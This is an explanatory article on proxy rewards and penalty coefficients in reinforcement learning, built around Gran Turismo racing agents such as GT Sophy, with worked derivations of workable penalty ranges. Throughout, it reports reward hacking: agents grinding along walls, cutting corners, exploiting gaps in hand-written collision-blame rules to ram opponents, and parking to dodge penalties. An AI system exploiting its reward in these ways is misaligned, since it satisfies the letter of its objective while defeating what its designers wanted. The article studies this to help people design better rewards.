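# Penalty Coefficients and Shaped Rewards as Proxy Objectives in Reinforcement Learning

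## What is a proxy reward, and why do designers add penalties and bonuses?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward. The designer decides what earns reward. Often the true objective, which is what the designer wants, is hard to measure or gives the program too little to learn from, so the designer substitutes a proxy reward, a formula that a computer can evaluate at every step. The proxy is commonly a sum of several terms, each with a hand-chosen coefficient, and the learned behaviour depends on the coefficients as well as the terms.

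### States, actions and returns

Suppose a simulated car should lap a track quickly without touching the walls. The program that drives it is the agent. About ten times a second, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, which might include the car's speed, its heading, its distance to the edges of the track and the curvature of the road ahead. It responds with an action, in this case a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and in practice is usually a neural network. After each action, the agent receives a single number called the reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes the usual mathematical model of this setting, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current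 state and action.

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no end, and it favors collecting rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at fifteen steps away and 0.84 at seventeen. As a rough guide, an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T looks T steps ahead, so with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

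The same policy can earn different returns on different runs because of chance, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and there may be several optimal policies. "Optimal" here means optimal only for the reward the designer supplied, so an optimal policy can still be useless for the designer's purpose.

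### Why lap time makes a poor training signal

Lap time is the obvious reward for a racing car, but Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) decided against it in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* because it is sparse and changes in it are hard to attribute to particular actions. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 750 of them in a 75-second lap and then receives one number. If the lap was two tenths faster than the last, the gain may have come from braking later at one corner or steering less on a straight, and the car may still have made a mistake elsewhere. An untrained agent may not finish a lap, and then it has nothing to learn from. Discounting also weakens the effect of the reward on early decisions. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of that lap has a weight of 0.99⁷⁵⁰, or about 0.0005, at the first decision.

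Lap time thus correctly measures one thing the designer wants, but it is hard to learn from. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) write that designers use proxies because they may be easier to optimise than the true objective, as here, or easier to measure. Their example of the second reason is a recommender system that should serve its users' well-being, for which engineers substitute clicks or watch time. The racing car has both problems if the designer also wants it to drive "cleanly", since no sensor measures cleanliness.

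The standard replacement for lap time is a progress reward. Fuchs and colleagues project the car's position onto the centre line of the track and reward the agent at each step with the distance it has advanced along that line since the previous step. These rewards add up to the total distance advanced, so the car that collects the most undiscounted reward in a given time has got furthest round the track. Weaving earns nothing extra, because only distance along the centre line counts. The agent also receives each reward soon after the actions that produced it.

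Discounted progress is a close but imperfect proxy for a short lap time when γ is high enough. Fuchs and colleagues describe the choice of γ as a trade-off between a reward that is easy to attribute but biased towards the short term and one that is closer to the real goal. Suppose, for example, that braking for a corner loses 10 metres of progress now, while failing to brake leads to a crash that loses 100 metres five seconds, or fifty steps, later. At γ = 0.99, the later loss still counts for about 60 metres, so the agent does better by braking. At γ = 0.95, it counts for only about 8 metres, and the agent does better by not braking. The designer can raise γ, which makes rewards harder to attribute again, or add a second term that punishes the crash when it happens. Fuchs and colleagues added a penalty for wall contact that grows with the square of the car's speed.

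### The weighted sum

With several terms the reward at each step takes the general form

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each rᵢ is a reward term, such as metres of progress or seconds of wall contact, and each wᵢ is its coefficient, negative for a penalty. The return is itself a sum, so it splits in the same way:

J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π)

Here Jᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of term i under policy π. To compare policies, we need only n numbers for each one (for example, distance in metres and time against the wall in seconds), and the coefficients determine how the agent trades one against another. This approach assumes that such a trade always makes sense, which is a version of what reinforcement learning researchers call the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be expressed as maximising a single cumulative number. As Murphy remarks, whether the hypothesis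 is true depends on what one means by a goal.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant c doesn't change which policies are preferred, because every expected return J(π) becomes cJ(π), and cJ(π) is greater than cJ(π′) exactly when J(π) is greater than J(π′). A reward that gives 1 point per metre and deducts 50 points per second of wall contact therefore specifies the same task as one that gives 2 points and deducts 100. In both cases, a second of wall contact cancels the reward for 50 metres of progress. Only the ratios of the coefficients matter, so a reward with n terms leaves n − 1 numbers to choose. It is convenient to fix the coefficient of progress at 1, as Fuchs and colleagues in effect did, which left them only the coefficient for wall contact to choose. The size of a penalty, such as 100, is meaningful only relative to the other rewards the agent can receive.

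In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat rewards geometrically, for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. They represent a reward as a vector with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The policy's expected return is the sum of each reward times the matching frequency. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes the vector's length but not its direction. They show that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if the angle between their vectors is zero, after projecting out the part of each reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return.

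Some training algorithms, including soft actor-critic, which trained the Gran Turismo agents, add a weighted bonus for randomness in the agent's actions to keep it exploring. If a designer doubles every coefficient in the reward but leaves the bonus's weight alone, exploration becomes half as important relative to the reward, and training may come out differently. Adding a constant to the reward can also change what the agent learns. An extra point at every step raises every policy's return equally if the task never ends. But if a crash ends the run, the extra point rewards the agent for staying on the track longer, and deducting a point at every step rewards it for crashing early.

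### Shaping rewards and real preferences

Designers add terms for different reasons, and the finished formula does not show why each one was added. With a shaping reward, a designer who has some idea of what good states look like rewards the agent for reaching them, so that it does not have to find the sparse reward by chance. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the shaping reward instead of achieving what the designer wanted. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, let it go and touch it again instead of trying to win.

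A penalty can instead express something the designer wants. If the car is real, or if the rules of the race forbid contact, avoiding walls matters in itself, and the designer should accept a slower lap to achieve it. One way to distinguish the two cases is to imagine an agent that already drives as well as anyone could wish, and ask whether the designer would mind removing the term from all further training. The designer could remove a shaping reward but would have to keep a penalty that expresses a real preference, because without it the agent could drift into scraping the wall wherever that saves a hundredth of a second.

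A shaping term should leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, and one restricted form, potential-based shaping, has been proven to do so. A preference penalty, by contrast, should change which policies are optimal when the fastest policy hits walls.

Fuchs and colleagues wanted their Gran Turismo agent to achieve the lowest lap time. Hitting a wall slows the car, so a far-sighted agent would have had reason to avoid most contact even without a penalty. They added a wall penalty to offset the short-term bias of discounting, which is a distortion in the proxy reward. Someone building a real car could use the same formula because they prefer to avoid collisions, and might well want a much larger coefficient.

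### Goodhart's law

In ordinary driving, more progress goes with better driving. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, describes the trouble with relying on such a regularity. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how the quantity of money in Britain depended on incomes and interest rates and found the relationship quite stable. The Bank used his work as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that banks, now free to compete, offered such high interest on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money straight back into a bank. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries in those years, and the failure was almost always worst for whichever definition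 of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. Goodhart joked about this in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the law's original form, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording came later and is broader. Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Marilyn Strathern drew on Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities, and wrote the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

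The older version suits reinforcement learning better because it concerns a relationship between two quantities and is stated only as a tendency. Steele stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For an agent, the counterpart of those institutions is the range of policies from which the designer judged the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues similarly describe a misspecified proxy as one that correlates with the true objective across some distribution of policies but is not robustly aligned with it. A designer who has watched human drivers or half-trained agents has seen progress and good driving increase together. But training searches for the policy with the highest return, including among policies nobody has watched. If one of those earns more proxy reward than good driving does, a sufficiently thorough search will settle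 on it.

Not every proxy has to fail. If the policy with the highest proxy return is also the best under the true objective, further optimization only brings the agent closer to that policy.

### Reward hacking and three ways for a proxy to be wrong

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. Specification gaming means much the same thing, satisfying the letter of a specification but not its intent, though writers also use the term for systems that learn by other methods, such as simulated evolution. Surprising behavior can still be what the designer wanted, as when a car laps faster and cleanly by taking a line no human would try. Bad behavior can also come from inadequate training, as when an agent hits walls even though avoiding them would earn more reward. But if hitting walls earns more, better training will only make the agent hit them more reliably,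 so the designer has to change the reward.

The change a proxy needs depends on how it departs from the true objective. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in their experiments. They sort the departures into three kinds and illustrate each with road traffic.

- Misweighting: the proxy has the right terms and the wrong coefficients. Suppose a city wants short commutes and also gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. A traffic controller whose reward gives acceleration too small a coefficient will tolerate more emissions than the city would.
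- Ontological misspecification: the proxy captures the right concept with the wrong measure. One can define congestion as a long average commute or as a low average speed, and the two usually move together. They come apart when a car stands still. Among twenty cars, a stationary one can lower the average speed by no more than a twentieth, while its commute grows for as long as it waits.
- Scope misspecification: the proxy measures the right thing over only part of the domain. A city that finds it too costly to monitor every road might monitor speeds on highways alone, and so push the congestion onto local streets.

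The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Leaving out a term is the same as giving it a coefficient of zero, which looks like an extreme misweighting, yet Pan and colleagues class a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as ontological. The distinction still matters for the racing car. If its reward includes progress and all wall contact, and those are what the designer cares about, some coefficient will match the designer's preference between them. But if the reward counts contact only at the corners that have sensors, no coefficient will discourage the agent from hitting the wall elsewhere.

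## What happened when racing agents were penalised for hitting walls and other cars?

Researchers at Sony and several universities have spent years training racing agents in Gran Turismo, a series of PlayStation racing games with realistic car physics. Their papers describe what the agents did when the reward had no penalty for contact, when the penalty was too weak or too strong, and when it covered the wrong events. The early agents drove alone to set lap times. Later agents raced against some of the best human players, and penalties for touching other cars were harder to design than penalties for touching walls.

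### A car alone on the track

Fuchs and colleagues trained their agents in Gran Turismo Sport. The game cannot run faster than real time, so they gathered experience from four PlayStation 4 consoles, each of which simulated twenty cars at once. During training, the agent made ten decisions a second, and its reward at each step was

r = progress − c_w v², if the car was touching a wall

r = progress, otherwise

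where v is the car's speed and c_w, the coefficient of the wall penalty, was 5 × 10⁻⁴. The discount factor γ was 0.98 for the slower of their two cars, a Mazda Demio, and 0.982 for the faster one, an Audi TT Cup. The agents therefore looked between five and six seconds ahead.

If we measure progress in metres and speed in metres per second, a car scraping along a wall at 50 m/s (180 km/h) earns 5 points for progress at each step and loses 1.25 for contact. At 5 m/s, it earns 0.5 points and loses about 0.01. The penalty is proportional to the square of the speed, as in the formula for kinetic energy. Fuchs and colleagues justify this by saying that the acceleration a car loses when it hits a wall depends on the car's energy.

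Without the penalty, the agents ground along the walls in sharp curves instead of braking. Fuchs and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty, which deducts the same amount for contact at any speed. The agent did not react to a weak fixed penalty, and with a strong one it braked fully and stood still to avoid touching a wall. They don't report the sizes they tried, so a fixed penalty of intermediate size might have worked.

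Standing still was probably the best policy the agent had found, even though a parked car earns no reward and a car that laps cleanly earns a great deal. An untrained agent hits walls often, even when it drives slowly, and a strong fixed penalty applies in full each time. When the penalty grows with the square of the speed, the agent receives almost no penalty for bumping into walls at low speed while it learns to steer.

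Agents trained with the speed-scaled penalty beat every human player in the comparison. On the first track, the Audi lapped in 1:15.913, against 1:16.062 for the fastest of 52,303 human players, and the Mazda lapped in 1:39.408, against 1:39.445 for the fastest of 28,083. The margin was widest on a harder track with long straights and a hairpin, where the Audi lapped in 2:06.701, against 2:07.319 for the fastest of 52,335 players. The agent had learned to start braking about 100 metres before the hairpin.

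The agents still drove very close to the walls. Fuchs and colleagues invited a top player to race in the same settings, and he called the agent's driving very aggressive. He said he could technically drive the same line, but in 999 attempts out of 1,000 he would touch the wall and ruin the lap.

### Is hitting the wall slow or fast?

Fuchs and colleagues blame the grinding on discounting, which gives too little weight to the distance lost later by not braking. Suppose that grinding round a corner immediately gains 10 metres over braking, but leaves the car slower, so it loses 2 metres in each of the next ten seconds and ends up 10 metres behind. At γ = 0.98, the later 20-metre loss counts for only about 8.7 metres, so the agent does better by grinding. It does better by braking at γ = 0.9896, which several later Gran Turismo agents use, because the loss then counts for about 12.5 metres.

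Other papers give a different reason for penalising wall contact. In *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that worked partly from images of the game screen. They used the same reward formula as Fuchs and colleagues, and the Mazda and Tokyo expressway course from one of the earlier experiments, but they write that the penalty prevents the agent from learning to save time by hitting a wall. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, say that their wall penalty stops the agent from exploiting walls to change direction quickly. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, describe theirs in nearly the same terms.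 A car normally has to slow down for a sharp corner because its tyres can supply only limited sideways force, but hitting a wall can supply the extra force needed to turn at a higher speed.

These explanations have different consequences for the designer. If discounting causes the contact, the fastest lap is one without contact, and the proxy reward misrepresents lap time. Contact should then become rarer as γ rises, and a penalty of the right size should make the car faster. A designer who cared only about lap time could drop the penalty once γ was high enough.

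If using the wall really is a quicker way round the corner, then the lap-time objective itself rewards contact. Raising γ will not help, and further training will make the agent better at using the wall. The penalty will make laps slower, but the designer should accept this because lap time omits the rule that cars should not lean on walls. In the terms of the previous section, the penalty then expresses a real preference and will remain necessary however much the agent improves.

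The published evidence doesn't settle whether wall contact saves time. In one test, Fuchs and colleagues delayed the trained agent's reactions by 100 milliseconds. It braked too late for the sharpest curve, touched the wall and lost 1.4 seconds over the lap, which suggests that contact slows the car. But this agent had learned to avoid walls and touched this one by accident. An agent that had practised using the wall might lose much less. The later agents with γ = 0.9896 look almost ten seconds ahead, and their designers still kept a wall penalty. That fits the view that wall contact saves time, though the designers may simply have kept a term that had worked before. A lap time for the agents that ground along the walls would have helped, but Fuchs and colleagues don't give one.

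Each explanation could also be right at different corners. Before a long straight, a car that scrapes the wall stays slower for many seconds and probably loses time overall. Between two tight bends, it would have to slow down anyway, so it has less speed to lose.

### GT Sophy's penalties for walls and cut corners

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), which Sony AI built to race against other cars as well as to set lap times. Its reward is a weighted sum of progress, a bonus for passing and several penalties. The designers tuned the coefficients by hand for each of three tracks.

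The wall penalty resembles the one in the earlier work, but it also measures how long the contact lasts:

wall penalty = −(seconds of wall contact since the last step) × (speed in km/h)²

The off-course penalty has the same form, with seconds off course in place of seconds of contact. The game counts a car as off course when at least three of its tyres are out of bounds. The progress reward measures distance along the centre line, so a car can gain a lot of progress very quickly by cutting across the inside of a corner. Wurman and colleagues therefore gave no progress reward while the car was off course, and added the penalty to further discourage corner cutting.

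Wurman and colleagues changed the off-course penalty for one track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, where the Le Mans 24-hour race takes place. The car they used there can exceed 300 km/h, and the corners are particularly easy to cut. The squared formula multiplies the time off course by the square of the speed, so a tenth of a second off course gives a penalty of 9,000 at 300 km/h and 2,250 at 150 km/h, before the coefficient. To keep these values from growing too large, they multiplied the time by the speed itself at Sarthe, which gives 30 and 15. They then doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes, which are tight sequences of bends.

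GT Sophy trains a neural network to predict future rewards, and larger prediction errors cause larger adjustments to the network. Wurman and colleagues found that the errors from a few very large penalties made training unstable, so they also capped the size of the adjustments. The penalty at Sarthe has a different form partly because the agent could learn from it more easily, not because leaving the track matters less there.

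Wurman and colleagues tested the off-course penalty by removing it and retraining the agent to drive alone on another track, Lago Maggiore. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Reward | Lap time | Laps within the course boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 114.47 s | 98% |
| Without the off-course penalty | 115.07 s | 90% |

Without the penalty, the agent left the track more often, as expected. It also became slower, which is more surprising because cutting corners shortens the route. Wurman and colleagues don't explain this in detail, but they describe the penalties as shaping rewards that quickly give the agent feedback for staying on the track and driving fast. The penalty may therefore have helped the agent learn a good line. It also enforces a rule of the game, which punishes cars for leaving the course, so a designer could not safely remove it even after the agent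 had learned to drive.

The 0.6-second difference is large at this level. When three leading players tried to beat GT Sophy's lap times in July 2021, Valerio Gallo drove Lago Maggiore in 114.466 seconds and lost to the agent by about 0.2 seconds. An agent trained without the off-course penalty would, on average, have lost to him.

### Following instead of passing

When there are other cars on the track, an agent can collect a high progress reward without trying to win. Wurman and colleagues found that if an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it. The progress reward depends on distance covered, not position, so a car close behind a fast leader receives almost as much as the leader does. Passing would gain a few metres but risk a serious collision, so the agent had little reason to try.

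An extra reward had also been needed in earlier work. In *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Lin and colleagues (2021) added an overtaking reward to the progress reward, along with separate penalties for hitting walls and hitting cars. One of their coefficients sets the trade-off between overtaking aggressively and avoiding collisions. Wurman and colleagues likewise rewarded GT Sophy for gaining ground on nearby opponents and penalised it by the same amount for losing ground to them. Because the agent was rewarded for passing, the designers had to stop it from forcing its way past other cars.

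### When is a collision the agent's fault?

Walls don't move, so a car that hits one has usually made a mistake. When two cars touch, either driver may be at fault, or neither. In motor racing, judges called stewards decide, and they tolerate a small amount of accidental contact and consider the context when they assign penalties. The game's contact data showed GT Sophy only that contact had occurred, not who had caused it or whether a steward would have punished it.

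Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team at first penalised its racing agent for every collision. In tests against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking when other cars were near and giving way when they approached. To see the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

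This was a reasonable response to the reward. The penalty applied to collisions that opponents caused as well as to the agent's own, and the only sure way to avoid them was to stay away from other cars. In a real race, opponents who noticed the agent doing this could have driven straight at it and made it move aside.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent had caused. They considered training a classifier to decide which driver was to blame, but they had too few labelled examples for it to learn from. Instead they wrote rules by hand, based on the collisions they had and on conversations with stewards. They tried several sets of rules, but each left some way of hitting an opponent without penalty, and the agents learned to use it. Wurman and colleagues report that as the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies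 much too aggressive.

The problem became urgent a little over a week before GT Sophy's first public event, in July 2021. In a test race, the agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when others tried to pass. The players told the team that stewards would disqualify such agents.

A larger coefficient would not have solved this, because when a rule wrongly classes a collision as blameless, the penalty is zero whatever the coefficient. This is the problem of scope from the previous section.

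In the remaining week, the team switched to a small penalty for any collision and larger ones for collisions that were especially bad or probably the agent's fault. The collision penalty had three parts, each with its own coefficient:

- The any-collision penalty is a fixed amount whenever the agent touches another car, whoever is to blame.
- The rear-end penalty applies when the agent hits a car in front of it. It grows with the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities, so a hard shunt costs far more than a light touch.
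- The unsporting-collision penalty, used only at Sarthe, is a further fixed amount when the agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collides in a bend without having been hit from behind.

The any-collision penalty closed the loopholes by penalising all contact with other cars. This penalty could stay small because the other two terms dealt with the worst behaviour. At Sarthe, where high speeds make collisions hard to avoid, Wurman and colleagues found that simply increasing the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision penalty to discourage contact without that effect.

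GT Sophy lost the July event to a team of four leading Japanese players by 86 points to 70. Sony AI reports that its cars received two penalties and one warning for collisions, while the human drivers received one penalty. After further changes to the training, the neural network, the rewards and the opponents, GT Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52. In the final race of the rematch, at Sarthe, the agents still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

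Wurman and colleagues later removed parts of the collision penalty from the October reward to see how much each contributed. They trained some agents without the term that penalised any collision and others with no collision penalties, and raced them at Sarthe in teams of four. Removing more of the penalty made the agents notably more aggressive. The test drivers and stewards judged both versions much too unsportsmanlike, so the terms aimed at clear faults were not enough on their own.

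### The same penalty with better drivers

A penalty for any collision made the agent too cautious in the first tests but worked in October. Sony AI attributes the difference to two changes outside the reward. The agent had become better at driving near other cars, and it had trained against better opponents.

The same collision penalty can produce different behaviour as an agent's skill changes, because the expected penalty depends on how likely the agent is to collide. An unskilled agent that often hits the car beside it does better by staying away, while a more skilled agent that rarely makes contact can drive close with little expected penalty.

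Some of the improvement came from larger neural networks, a better learning algorithm and practice in difficult racing situations. The agent also received better information about other cars. An early version sensed them with imaginary rays, each measuring the distance to the first car in its path. The agent could not detect a car between two rays, or tell from a single distance whether a car was speeding up or braking. The final version received the position, velocity and acceleration of each nearby car, in separate lists for cars ahead and behind.

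GT Sophy learns from its opponents what other drivers are likely to do. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself does not expect this, so it can run into the back of the human's car and receive a penalty. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of the game's built-in drivers and agents from earlier experiments.

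To measure the effect of this choice, they trained five agents with each of three sets of opponents, then raced them in teams against the October version of GT Sophy at Sarthe. Agents that had trained only against the built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions, because those drivers behaved too much alike to prepare them for other opponents. Agents that had trained against opponents that tended to cause accidents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept their distance and were not competitive. Agents that had trained against the well-behaved mixture scored best and had the fewest questionable collisions.

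Changing the training opponents could make the agent too rough or too timid, just as changing the coefficient could. Copying a collision coefficient from one project to another is therefore risky, even if the formula is the same. A designer who sees a timid agent also cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the penalty is too large, the agent is too unskilled or its opponents have been too violent.

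### Penalties in racing agents since 2024

Recent agents mostly use simpler versions of these terms. Vasco and colleagues trained an agent that drives alone in Gran Turismo 7 using camera images and measurements from the car itself. Its wall penalty multiplies the time in contact by the speed rather than the squared speed, and its off-course penalty has the same form. Both have a coefficient of 10.

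Time multiplied by speed is distance, so this penalty is in effect proportional to how far the car travels along the wall. If speed is in metres per second, a coefficient of 10 means that each metre of scraping cancels the reward for 10 metres of progress, at any speed. Fuchs and colleagues' penalty cancels only a quarter of the reward for progress at 180 km/h, and less at lower speeds. Despite the heavier penalty, Vasco and colleagues' agent beat the fastest human time in 94% of its test laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and all of them at Spa, with more than 130,000 human players in each comparison. A heavy wall penalty does not by itself prevent fast driving, at least when it shrinks as the car slows and the agent can learn to avoid contact.

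Lee and colleagues extended this agent to races against nineteen built-in drivers. They set the penalty coefficient to 20 for wall contact and 10 for leaving the track. When the agent touched another car, it lost 6 points plus 0.5 times the square of the difference in speed, regardless of who was at fault. The agent consistently won after starting in last place, but at Sarthe it spent more time in contact with other cars than a human champion did. Lee and colleagues think randomness in the game probably explains this, because small differences at the start can put the cars in very different positions by the first corner, where most of the collisions happen.

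Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, compare automatically written rewards with the expert-designed reward of a recent version of Sony AI's GT Sophy. That reward still includes a collision penalty that depends on fault, along with a constant one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, start from a default Gran Turismo 7 reward with the same coefficient of 0.5 on the squared difference in speed. They then learn the weights for collisions and overtaking from preferences between recorded drives, to make the agent more or less aggressive.

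Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues worked outside Gran Turismo. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), they trained an agent in simulation and then ran it on a real car about a tenth of full size. They used a fixed penalty, the form that failed for Fuchs and colleagues. The agent loses 25 points for any collision with a wall or another car, and the run ends, so it also loses whatever it could have earned afterwards. Standing still doesn't help, because a run also ends if the car makes no progress for five steps. The progress reward shrinks when the car comes within about half a metre of an obstacle, which gives the agent a reason to turn away before it hits anything.

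Steiner and colleagues at first included a bonus for overtaking. They removed it because agents trained with it drove poorly when there was no car directly in front of them, which the team regarded as reward hacking. The final agent still learned to overtake, since a slower car ahead limits progress. On the real track it passed its opponent in 87% of attempts, compared with 56% for an agent trained without other cars. Wurman and colleagues had needed a passing bonus because their agent would otherwise follow fast opponents rather than pass them. In Steiner and colleagues' training, the opponents had a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and the agent could reach 2, so following would have reduced its progress by a quarter.

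Ghisi, Essenziale and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation*, apply the Gran Turismo reward terms to a motorbike. They describe their wall penalty as based on kinetic energy, following Fuchs and colleagues, but their formula uses speed rather than its square. They also penalise standing still, moving backwards, and several kinds of unstable leaning and steering that only matter on two wheels. They set the coefficients using expert knowledge.

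The table compares the penalties for contact in these agents. Time means time in contact since the last step.

| Agent | Touching a wall | Touching another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | 0.0005 × speed² at each step | None; the car drives alone |
| Wurman and colleagues | Time × speed², with a coefficient for each track | Fixed penalty for any contact, more for hitting a car from behind, and more for likely fault at Sarthe |
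| Vasco and colleagues | 10 × time × speed | None; the car drives alone |
| Lee and colleagues | 20 × time × speed | 6, plus 0.5 × (difference in speed)² |
| Steiner and colleagues | 25, and the run ends | 25, and the run ends |
| Ghisi and colleagues | Time × speed, with a coefficient set by expert knowledge | None; the bike rides alone |

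## How large must a penalty be, and can it be too large?

If a penalty is too small, the agent accepts the unwanted event to go faster, and if it is too large, the agent gives up the task to avoid the event. There is usually a range of coefficients in between for which the intended behaviour earns the most reward. A designer can estimate that range from how much progress each way of driving makes and how much contact it involves.

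### Deriving the workable range

Take a reward with a coefficient of 1 on progress and a single penalty with coefficient c. Let P(π) be the expected progress under policy π, and N(π) the expected amount of the penalised event, such as the number of steps spent touching a wall. The expected return is

J(π) = P(π) − cN(π)

Call the policy the designer wants π*. It is optimal if no other policy π earns more, so for every π we need P(π*) − cN(π*) ≥ P(π) − cN(π), or

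c[N(π) − N(π*)] ≥ P(π) − P(π*)

What this requires of c depends on how much contact π involves.

- If π has more contact than π*, then c ≥ [P(π) − P(π*)] / [N(π) − N(π*)].
- If π has less contact than π*, dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, and c ≤ [P(π*) − P(π)] / [N(π*) − N(π)].
- If they have the same amount of contact, c drops out, and π* must simply make at least as much progress.

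Each fraction is a break-even coefficient, at which the two policies earn the same return. Each rougher policy sets a minimum for c, and each more cautious policy sets a maximum. The workable range runs from the highest minimum to the lowest maximum.

The following numbers are invented. They describe four ways of spending ten seconds, or 100 steps, on a track.

| Behaviour | Progress | Steps in contact | Speed during contact |
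|---|---|---|---|
| Clean driving | 300 m | 1 | 30 m/s |
| Grinding along the wall | 320 m | 20 | 40 m/s |
| Parking | 0 m | 0 | – |
| A novice's attempt to drive | 100 m | 50 | 10 m/s |

Suppose the penalty is a fixed c points for each step in contact. Clean driving earns 300 − c and grinding earns 320 − 20c, so clean driving is better when c is above 20/19, or about 1.05. Parking earns nothing, so clean driving beats it when c is below 300. The workable range appears to be wide, from about 1.05 to 300.

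But the inequalities have to hold for every policy, and nobody can list all the policies. A range calculated from a handful of them can only shrink as the designer thinks of more. For instance, if the car could also drive 298 metres with no contact, that policy would beat the intended one whenever c exceeded 2, though the designer would hardly mind in this case.

### Why a novice parks

An upper edge of 300 assumes that the agent can already drive cleanly. Early in training it can't, and its best attempt to drive earns 100 − 50c, which is less than parking earns once c is above 2. At c = 3, clean driving would earn 297 points, but the novice loses 50 by driving and none by parking. It learns to park, and then gathers little experience from which to learn anything else. In practice the upper edge is therefore about 2, because it depends on how well the agent drives early in training. The range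 from 1.05 to 2 is narrow enough that a designer trying a few round numbers could easily miss it. Fuchs and colleagues may have done so when their agent ignored a weak fixed penalty and parked under a strong one.

Scaling the penalty by speed widens the range. With a squared-speed penalty, N is the sum of squared speeds over all steps in contact, which is 900 for clean driving, 32,000 for grinding and 5,000 for the novice. Clean driving now earns more than grinding when c is above 20/31,100, or about 0.00064, and driving earns the novice more than parking until c reaches 100/5,000, or 0.02.

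| Penalty for each step in contact | Grinding stops paying above | Novice parks above | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1.05 | 2 | 1.9 |
| c × speed | 0.026 | 0.2 | 7.7 |
| c × speed² | 0.00064 | 0.02 | 31 |

The fixed penalty charges the novice two and a half times as much as the grinding car. The squared penalty charges it less than a sixth as much. (The coefficient that Fuchs and colleagues used, 0.0005, happens to fall just below the last range, but the numbers in the example are invented and say nothing about their cars.)

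Some recent rewards combine a fixed penalty with one that grows with speed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which the penalty for a collision at v metres per second is C(1 + 0.1v) points. This is about C at walking pace and 4C at 30 m/s. Each agent has its own random C between 0 and 1 and receives it as an input, so a single network learns to drive at many settings. The purpose is to produce varied drivers.

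Penalties can also be too large for walking robots. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), penalised joint torque and speed to make a robot's movements smoother. With low penalties the robot moved unnaturally, and with high ones it stood still. They solved this by multiplying the penalties by a factor that starts small and grows towards 1 during training. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same problem and uses a similar schedule that starts from zero.

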